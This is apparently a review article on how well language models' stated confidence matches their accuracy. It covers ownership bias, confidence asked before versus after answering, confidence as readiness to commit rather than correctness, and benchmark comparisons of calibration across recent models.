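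Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies, but the papers fully described the scoring context for only 11 of the methods. Six of those read the score after a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five read it after a prompt that did. The review didn't use a random sample, so it doesn't show how common each practice is.

No scoring context is neutral, so Kim and Kang advise choosing the one that matches the use. For example, if a clinic's chatbot scores its own answers before sending them, the developer should measure the answers' token probabilities under the prompt that produced them, and set the threshold in that same context.

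### The model's answer or the user's?

A chat format labels each piece of text as the user's or the model's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested whether these labels affect a model's confidence in an answer. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

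They first compared three versions of each model: the base model, the instruction-tuned model (trained further to follow requests) without the chat format, and the instruction-tuned model with it. They read the probabilities each version gave to the option letters. They then presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how likely it was to be correct, using P(True), a percentage, or one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". With the chat format, they put the answer in either the model's message or the user's.

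The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Version | Letter probabilities | P(True) | Percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat format | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat format, answer in the model's message | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat format, answer in the user's message | – | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

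Instruction tuning made the models' confidence less reliable, although it raised their accuracy from 68% to 72%. It increased the ECE of the letter probabilities by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027.

Moving an answer from the user's message to the model's own message raised average confidence in it by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for labels. The increase varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 0.015 for the largest Llama model and 0.354 for the larger Qwen3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with increases of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 respectively.

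The model reported more confidence in an answer when it appeared in the model's own message than when it appeared in the user's, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call an "ownership bias". Flattery would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The model had not chosen most of the answers in its message, because the researchers put all four options there, three of them wrong, so placing an answer there was enough to raise confidence.

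The effect may not come entirely from ownership, because the wording changed too. When the answer was in the model's message, the request asked about "your answer" in a separate turn, but when it was in the user's message, the request asked about "the answer" in that same message. A test that kept the wording fixed would show how much the marks matter on their own.

Other evidence suggests that seeing its own answer makes a model more committed to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to choose again. In most conditions, the second prompt also included advice, supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible, compared with 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. Without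 advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer gave the model little new evidence about the city, since it had produced that answer from the same question.

Results are less consistent when nothing marks an answer as the model's own. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review code changes from two models on 25 programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. GPT's changes worked more often in the main experiment, so both differences may be partly justified.

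### Does presenting the answer as the user's improve discrimination?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose using this effect to improve calibration. The developer puts the model's answer in the user's message and asks there how confident the model is in it. The method requires no training, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all three ways of asking for confidence.

However, almost any reduction in confidence would improve results on their main test. The models rated all four options, so exactly 25% of the rated answers were correct, while average confidence was much higher. Average confidence fell by 0.181 and ECE by 0.179 for percentages, and by 0.268 and 0.261 for labels. Subtracting a constant from every score would have had nearly the same effect on ECE without changing which answers ranked highest.

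A program that always reported 0.25 would have had an ECE of 0 on this test and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. With the answers in the user's message, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for labels. Only the labels scored better than the constant, by less than 0.01.

On open-ended questions, where the model rated a single answer, the remedy also lowered ECE by an average of 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the question set and the way of asking. So the benefit doesn't come only from rating wrong options. But the paper doesn't report AUROC for any of its tests, so it can't show whether the remedy improves discrimination.

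Some evidence hints that the text around an answer sometimes changes confidence in it. In a plot of individual scores, some wrong options had confidence near 0 when they appeared in the user's message and up to 0.6 when they appeared in the model's. With labels, the two Qwen3 models had Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.064 after the change, which are too low unless their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC before the change is missing, however, and might already have been high.

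A direct test would check whether confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones. Kaddour and colleagues did this for a different remedy. They had coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks by themselves, attempt 100 tasks. A reviewer built on the same model then estimated whether each solution worked. In a second version, the reviewer had to look for bugs first.

| Model | Fall in confidence, working solutions | Fall in confidence, failed solutions | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug search |
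|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Searching for bugs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models. For GPT, it only lowered the reviewer's confidence regardless of whether the attempt had failed. An ordinary statistical correction to the standard scores gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, as it should, but neither difference was statistically significant.

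User framing is best treated as an easy way to reduce overconfidence until someone runs the same test on it. A clinic that adopted it would send more answers to doctors at any fixed confidence threshold, but those wouldn't necessarily be the ones most likely to be wrong. If the clinic had graded answers, it could check whether user framing raises AUROC.

### Asking before or after the answer

A developer can also ask for confidence before there is any answer. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the two requests concern different quantities:

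confidence before = P(correct | question)

confidence after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on six tries out of ten. Its ideal confidence before answering is 0.6, whichever answer follows. After answering, its ideal confidence is higher for right answers and lower for wrong ones, but still averages 0.6. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) therefore uses a model's success rate over several attempts as the target when training it to state its confidence before it answers.

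For ideal scores, waiting can only help:

Brier before − Brier after = average variance of the later score among answers to the same question

If the later score were 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, the Brier score in this example would fall from 0.24 to 0.

The advantage of asking for confidence before the model answers is speed. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a classifier on the internal states of Qwen3-8B. The classifier produced a score within 25 to 44 milliseconds when it used only the question, but took tens to hundreds of seconds when the model had to answer first. The later score had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC in both subject areas tested.

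Stated confidence doesn't always improve in this way. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asked six older open models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, either from the question alone or after answering. The table shows the AUROC.

| Model | Quiz questions, before | Quiz questions, after | Exam questions, before | Exam questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.591 | 0.783 | 0.497 | 0.590 |
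| Llama 2 13B | 0.582 | 0.512 | 0.538 | 0.501 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.742 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.653 | 0.736 | 0.544 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.631 | 0.687 | 0.519 | 0.629 |

Asking afterwards was better in 8 of the 12 comparisons. On the quiz questions, it greatly helped Llama 3 and greatly hurt Gemma 2.

Newer models also give mixed results. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 quiz questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. In the first request, the model had to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem. In the last, it saw its answer and had to give the probability that the answer was correct.

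| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, quiz | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, quiz | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

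The clearest gain was in Claude's confidence on mathematics, which ranked answers no better than chance when given before answering. On logic puzzles, Claude's confidence became less reliable after it had answered. Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty. The limit of 450 tokens per reply may also have cut some solutions short.

The ECE for that case is uncertain. Kale's earlier paper, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, reports nearly the same figures for Claude on all three kinds of task, except that its ECE on logic after answering is 0.27, an improvement. Claude's AUROC on logic fell in both papers.

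The earlier paper also tested five open models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their stated confidence had a higher AUROC after the answer than before it in all 15 combinations of model and subject, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. In every subject, classifiers that read the models' internal states before the answer had a higher average AUROC than confidence stated after it. Some information about whether the answer would be correct was therefore available before the answer, and the models' stated confidence didn't fully reflect it.

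An answer can also make a model's confidence less sensitive to whether a source is relevant. Liu and colleagues gave four models a document with each quiz question. When they asked for confidence before the answer, it was higher with a relevant document than with an irrelevant one on 79% of questions. When they asked afterwards, this fell to 66%. With either timing, replacing the right answer in the document with a wrong one lowered confidence on only about 20% of questions, even though it reduced Llama 3's accuracy from 89% to 36%.

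Coding agents are the main case where asking for confidence early seems to work better. Kaddour and colleagues let an agent read the code and estimate its chance of success before starting work. These estimates had a higher AUROC than a standard review of the finished solution for GPT (0.62 against 0.58), Claude (0.64 against 0.55) and Gemini (0.53 against 0.51), but with 100 tasks, none of the differences was significant. Early estimates weren't better calibrated overall, and Gemini's averaged 99% when only 22% of its solutions worked.

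The researchers suspect that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early estimate was 45%, with a warning that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. The reviewer saw tidy code, judged that the "logic seems sound" and gave the solution 82%, but it failed.

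## Does stated confidence track correctness or readiness to commit?

Suppose a clinic's chatbot sends patients every answer about diet and withholds every answer about drug doses, but is right equally often on both. A confidence score that was high for diet and low for doses would predict exactly which answers the chatbot sends, but it would not help identify the wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) notes that there is no scientific consensus on what stated confidence represents or where it comes from.

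### Answering first and deciding later

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested these two readings against each other. The main experiment used four models that answered without writing out their reasoning: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. They answered up to 2,000 SimpleQA questions with four options, and 500 science and engineering questions with ten options from a test called MMLU-Pro. Each question involved three requests:

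1. The model chose an option, and Kumaran computed its token confidence, using a temperature fitted on separate questions.
2. The model saw the question and its own answer, and stated how likely the answer was to be correct. It used one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100.
3. The model saw the question and its answer again, and chose whether to send the answer to a user or abstain.

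The request for confidence did not mention the later decision. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence score. The AUROC for correctness is the usual one. The AUROC for abstention is the probability that an answer the model sent had higher confidence than one it withheld. The difference between them is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the confidence labels were a good predictor of whether the model would send an answer or abstain (AUROC 0.80), but they predicted whether the answer was correct only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.53).

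| Model and question set | Gap, labels | Gap, numbers | Gap, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
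| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap was positive for the labels in all eight cases and close to zero for token confidence in six of them. One of the exceptions among the numbers arose because Gemma 4 wrote 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers, so its numbers varied too little to predict much.

Stated confidence labels predicted abstention about as well as token confidence did. Averaged over the eight cases, the AUROC for abstention was 0.74 for the labels and 0.73 for token confidence. For correctness, it was 0.59 for the labels and 0.71 for token confidence. The gap between the two AUROCs is therefore larger for the labels almost entirely because they predicted correctness less well.

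### Could a perfect confidence score show the same gap?

Kumaran acknowledges a competing explanation for a positive gap. Stated confidence might be only a noisy estimate of correctness, with the model abstaining whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. Confidence would then fully determine the decision, so its AUROC for abstention would be 1. Its AUROC for correctness would be lower, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still sometimes wrong.

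Even perfectly calibrated confidence can have a large gap between its AUROC for abstention and its AUROC for correctness. When calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their AUROC for correctness is 0.83. If the model abstains below any fixed threshold, their AUROC for abstention is 1, so the gap is 0.17. The average gap for stated confidence across all of Kumaran's tests was 0.16.

To separate the two explanations, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. A linear regression predicted stated confidence from token confidence, and the analysis kept what was left over:

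residual = stated confidence − (a + b × token confidence)

If the regression predicts 0.70 for an answer and the model states 0.90, the residual is 0.20. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. The reverse analysis removed the part of token confidence that it shared with the labels. The table gives the median AUROCs over the eight cases.

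| Signal after subtraction | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, labels | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

These results fit the readiness explanation, but they don't rule out the rival one. Write stated confidence as t + e, where t is the model's evidence and e is noise. The model abstains if t + e is below a threshold c, which is the same as

e < c − t

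If two answers have equal evidence, the model is more likely to withhold the one with the lower noise value. The noise therefore predicts abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The analysis counts against a different account, in which the model uses only its evidence to decide whether to answer, and the noise enters only when it states its confidence.

On either account, some of the variation in stated confidence carries over into the later decision without adding information about correctness. Part of the dispute is over what to call this residual variation. If it reflects a stable readiness to commit, it should also appear however the model is asked for its confidence. The evidence for this is mixed, since the rank correlation between labels and numbers ranged from 0.03 to 0.51.

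In several cases the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, which Kumaran treats as especially strong evidence against the rival account. But the subtraction alone can push the AUROC below 0.5. Gemma 4's stated confidence on MMLU-Pro was nearly constant, and its AUROC fell from 0.50 before the subtraction to 0.22 after it. This happened because subtracting a multiple of token confidence from a constant leaves a score that falls as token confidence rises.

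A regression using all the signals together avoids that problem. In predicting correctness, the labels and numbers each typically accounted for about 2% of the total explained variation uniquely, while token confidence uniquely accounted for 42% to 87%. For abstention, the labels varied widely in how much separate information they carried. On SimpleQA, subtracting token confidence left the labels with 91% of their predictive power above chance for Gemma 4, but only 17% for GPT-4o.

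### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the test with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning turned on. The models also answered hard graduate-level questions and free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16.

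Stated confidence can still be informative about correctness when the gap is positive. GPT-oss-120B's labels on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention. The one negative gap came from Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the AUROC was 0.62 for correctness and 0.54 for abstention.

Token confidence is a poorer comparison here because, by the end of a long chain of reasoning, a model often gives its chosen letter a probability near 1 whether or not that letter is correct. For some question sets, Kumaran therefore read the probabilities shortly before the end of the reasoning. Token confidence was available in only seven of the combinations, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of them. Because token confidence is such a weak signal, subtracting it from stated confidence can't show that what remains is unrelated to correctness.

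### What the internal states contain

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to look at a model's internal state just after its answer. Replacing that state in Gemma with an average one disrupted the confidence the model then stated.

Kumaran trained probes on the same position in Gemma 4, using SimpleQA. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct and another predicted whether the model would later abstain. For comparison, Kumaran also trained probes on the end of the question, before the list of options.

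| What the probe predicts | AUROC before the options | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Later decision | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Correctness | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The probe could therefore predict the decision before the model was asked to decide. The two probes also relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the internal state, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 would mean the same pattern and 0 means no relation). Gemma 3 gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness when measured after the answer.

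The early signal is not very surprising, because the request for a decision begins with the same text that the probe's input comes from, namely the question, the options and the model's answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal states for that text feed into the decision. The rise from 0.68 to 0.94 may not come from the answer, since the model also processed the options in between.

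Changing the model's internal state gives more direct evidence. Kumaran took the average difference between Gemma 4's states for answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part shared with token confidence. Shifting the state toward low confidence while the model decided whether to answer made it abstain more often. Shifting it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already abstained only 15% of the time. Shifting the state along the pattern specific to token confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of confidence appear to influence the decision.

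Other research suggests that models contain more information about correctness than their stated confidence conveys. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions and found that a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence.

### Does a model use its confidence to decide?

The overlap in wording could also affect the behavioural results, by making stated confidence look more closely tied to the decision than it is. Kumaran's requests for confidence and for a decision open with the same sentence, question, options and answer. As a check, Kumaran used a second version of the decision request that drops a warning to be careful, but it keeps the same opening. Token confidence comes from a different prompt that shows no earlier answer.

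A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), avoids the overlap by making abstention a fifth option on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, so the model never saw a previous answer when it decided. In all four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and one each from DeepSeek and Alibaba), stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. But adding stated confidence to token confidence and question difficulty improved predictions of abstention. The shared opening therefore can't explain the whole link.

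GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions when it could, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was only 5.4 percentage points higher than when it had to answer everything (69.1% compared with 63.7%). The share of all questions that it answered correctly fell from 63.7% to 30.0%.

The researchers also altered Gemma 3's internal state, using a pattern meant to shift its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence. But they derived the pattern from cases where the best option was either much more probable or only slightly more probable than the abstention option, so the pattern partly represented the choice to abstain, and some of the effect was built in. The experiment also concerned token confidence, not stated confidence.

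In a further test, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. At a threshold of only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when its token confidence was 80%.

Penalties for wrong answers seem to have much less influence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, and neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed significantly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a pass earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when

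chance of being correct > penalty / (1 + penalty)

This minimum rises from 9% to 99% over that range, so the models should have answered far less often at the top of the range. A rule based on their own stated confidence would have avoided large losses. Stated confidence can therefore contain useful information that a model doesn't use when deciding whether to answer, and a model's readiness to answer may not depend on what is at stake.

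### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether stated confidence changes with the answer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question they sampled 30 answers, then computed the probability of each possible confidence rating after each answer. They compared every pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

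JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Most of the divergences were close to zero, and the researchers concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. That may be too strong, because they treated values up to 0.1 as similar. A model that chose the top rating with probability 0.95 for one answer and 0.70 for another, and the next rating otherwise, would also score below 0.1. Some sampled answers may also be paraphrases of each other or equally wrong, in which case similar confidence would be reasonable. Still, Xia and colleagues' sensitivity scores, which allow for paraphrases, were low, which also suggests that stated confidence depends little on the answer.

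Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the problem with an actor's year of birth. The model reported 90% confidence when asked whether the actor was born in 1980, and 90% again when asked about 1990. They suggest that an uncertain model readily accepts whatever claim the prompt presents.

Seo and colleagues then trained models to make their confidence depend more on the answer. Each training example paired a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. The training rewarded giving the two answers different confidence ratings, giving the correct one the higher rating, and having average confidences that added up to 1. The table shows the results for Gemma 2. Another method, ConfTuner, uses a form of the Brier score to train a model's confidence to match correctness.

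| Gemma 2 9B | AUROC, trivia | ECE, trivia | AUROC, logic | ECE, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.527 | 0.219 | 0.509 | 0.391 |
| Told to consider its answer | 0.539 | 0.214 | 0.503 | 0.390 |
| ADVICE | 0.774 | 0.062 | 0.578 | 0.119 |
| ConfTuner | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.714 | 0.184 |

Training the model to consider its answer when stating its confidence helped, but simply telling it to do so hardly did. ConfTuner doesn't specifically train for this, yet it separated correct from incorrect answers even better, so ignoring the answer may be only one reason stated confidence is poor.

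Readiness to commit might reflect how familiar a question's topic is to the model. A model that rates the topic as familiar could state high confidence and later send its answer, whatever the answer was. Kumaran's results changed little after adjusting for question difficulty, but that measure was GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs, which may not reflect which topics are familiar to another model. A direct test would swap the answer while keeping the question and options fixed, then check whether confidence and the decision change together.

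Stated confidence can also change during a conversation without new evidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), most changes in stated confidence came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and varied with the number of turns. P(True) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well throughout, and changed mainly when someone contradicted the model with a wrong answer.

### Lucky guesses and easier questions

Multiple-choice grading counts lucky guesses as correct. A model that knows 45% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would get about 59% right. A confidence score that perfectly separated its knowledge from its guesses would have an AUROC of only 0.88 for correctness. If the model withheld exactly its guesses, the same score would have an AUROC of 1 for withholding, a gap of 0.12 that doesn't come from any fault in the score. Lucky guesses could inflate the gaps on SimpleQA in this way.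 They can't explain why token confidence did better than stated confidence on the same answers, since they lower the AUROC of both.

Stated confidence does much better in some other tests. Claude Sonnet 5's had an AUROC of 0.959 on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, which limits any possible gap, because

gap ≤ 1 − AUROC for correctness

Sonnet's gap there would be at most 0.04 even if its confidence predicted abstention perfectly. A large gap is possible only where stated confidence predicts correctness fairly weakly, as it did for most of the models and question sets Kumaran tested.

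### Consequences for each use

The AUROC for correctness matters when a clinic sends doubtful answers to a doctor, but the gap does not. If a clinic's chatbot withholds low-confidence answers, the clinic shouldn't take that as evidence that the answers are wrong. Token confidence was the better choice in all eight of Kumaran's tests without reasoning, though not consistently in the others. A clinic that lets the chatbot reply "I don't know" and also screens its answers by stated confidence gets less protection than from two independent checks, because these two checks tend to miss the same errors.

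Reading the number as a probability is riskier. GPT-4o's labels had an expected calibration error of 0.41 on MMLU-Pro. Recalibration could lower this error, but because the AUROC was only 0.62, it would mostly move the scores toward the average accuracy.

Readiness to commit could be most misleading in comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 had nearly the same accuracy, 64% and 65%, but GPT-4o abstained 72% of the time and Qwen 3 only 9%. Removing the warning to be careful cut GPT-4o's abstention rate to 35%, though its answers were exactly the same.

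## How closely does current models' confidence match their results?

In tests from 2026, commercial models' average stated confidence ranged from about 20 percentage points below their accuracy to more than 50 points above it. Much of that variation comes from differences between tasks. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about right when it read charts and 16 points too high when it searched documents. The confidence of its Ultra version was 51 points too high when it forecast which unsolved mathematical problems it could solve.

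### Two hundred private questions

The widest comparison of models comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and kept them private so that models could not train on them. There were 50 questions of each kind:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
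- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
- exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times, each time giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The table shows eight of them. Its last column is the uncertainty term, which is the Brier score a model would get if it always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence.

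| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
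| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, but Opus's confidence was more informative. Opus improved by 44% on its constant forecast, which gives every question the same confidence, while Gemini improved by 28%. Gemini matched Opus's score because it got more questions right, which lowers the Brier score even if confidence is uninformative.

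ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always reports 25%. Five models did worse than that. But a guesser who is right a quarter of the time is easier to forecast than a model that is right two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser, yet its confidence still improved on its own constant forecast. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would both have scored better by reporting one fixed number.

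Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Overall, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy was modest, because it can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE), which was about 7 points. A clinic that had a doctor check every answer below a confidence threshold would check somewhat more answers than necessary.

On the unknowable questions, models tended to report 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that. The wrong options may have been less plausible than intended. The prompt probably also contributed to this mismatch, since it defined 25 as "you are guessing randomly among the 4 options".

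Mixing such different kinds of question in one test also makes confidence look better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation. A model can do fairly well just by giving 25% confidence to any question whose answer is unknowable and high confidence to any it can calculate.

The human baseline is a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Opus's lead of 0.002 over the volunteer is smaller than the variation between its runs. The volunteer's published accuracy figures are also inconsistent, with 70.5% overall but an average of 66% across the four kinds of question.

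### Newer models and longer reasoning

Each release of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models in the comparison had a better Brier score than the one before it. Opus went from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, and Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models were not always better, however, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than either of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

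Models that judge other models' output show a similar trend. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the models' stated confidence better than their predecessors' verdicts did. This is evidence of consistency, but even a perfectly consistent judge could be confident in wrong verdicts.

Models that reason at length before answering are usually better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, on six question sets, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and removing the parts where a model explored alternatives or revised an earlier step made it significantly worse. The other models also became better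 calibrated when examples in the prompt guided them to reason this way.

Greater accuracy could produce part of such a gain, as it did when Chhikara gave models a list of options.

*Confidence Bench* has a cleaner comparison, because it ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort.

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Variation between runs (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.016 |
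| Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.006 |
| High | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.010 |

Moving from low to standard effort improved the Brier score by 0.024. The change in accuracy alone would have improved a constant forecast's score by only about 0.009, so most of the gain came from better confidence. High effort did not improve the score further. With only three runs per setting, even the gain from low to standard effort is somewhat uncertain. Kale also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ranked its answers to logic puzzles less well after it had worked on them, which is another reason not to assume that more reasoning always helps.

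In the newest models, reasoning effort and model updates both change accuracy, so a calibration result applies to one version of a model at one effort setting. On the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues used, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 94.9% of single tries at low effort and 97.8% at its highest setting. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.7% at its highest setting, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 93.4%. If Fable's average confidence had stayed the same between the two versions, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have changed by nearly 8 points.

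### The same confidence on harder documents

Short questions don't test most of what companies now ask models to do. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions that an analyst might have to answer from it. One question required finding which version of a fund's rules was in force on a certain date and whether it allowed a purchase. The models searched the files with ordinary software tools, then gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of supporting files.

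Each model answered every question three times in a clean folder, which held only the relevant documents, and three times in a full folder, which also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez published confidence and accuracy in four bands. The averages in the table combine those bands and leave out the 14 full-folder answers that came without a number. The AUROC treats answers in the same band as ties, so it misses any differences in confidence within a band.

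| Model | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, full | Accuracy, full | AUROC, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9 | 85.2 | 93.8 | 72.8 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 82.9 | 97.7 | 78.9 | 0.57 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.6 | 82.9 | 94.5 | 74.0 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.4 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 74.0 | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 80.5 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 91.5 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 81.1 | 0.76 |

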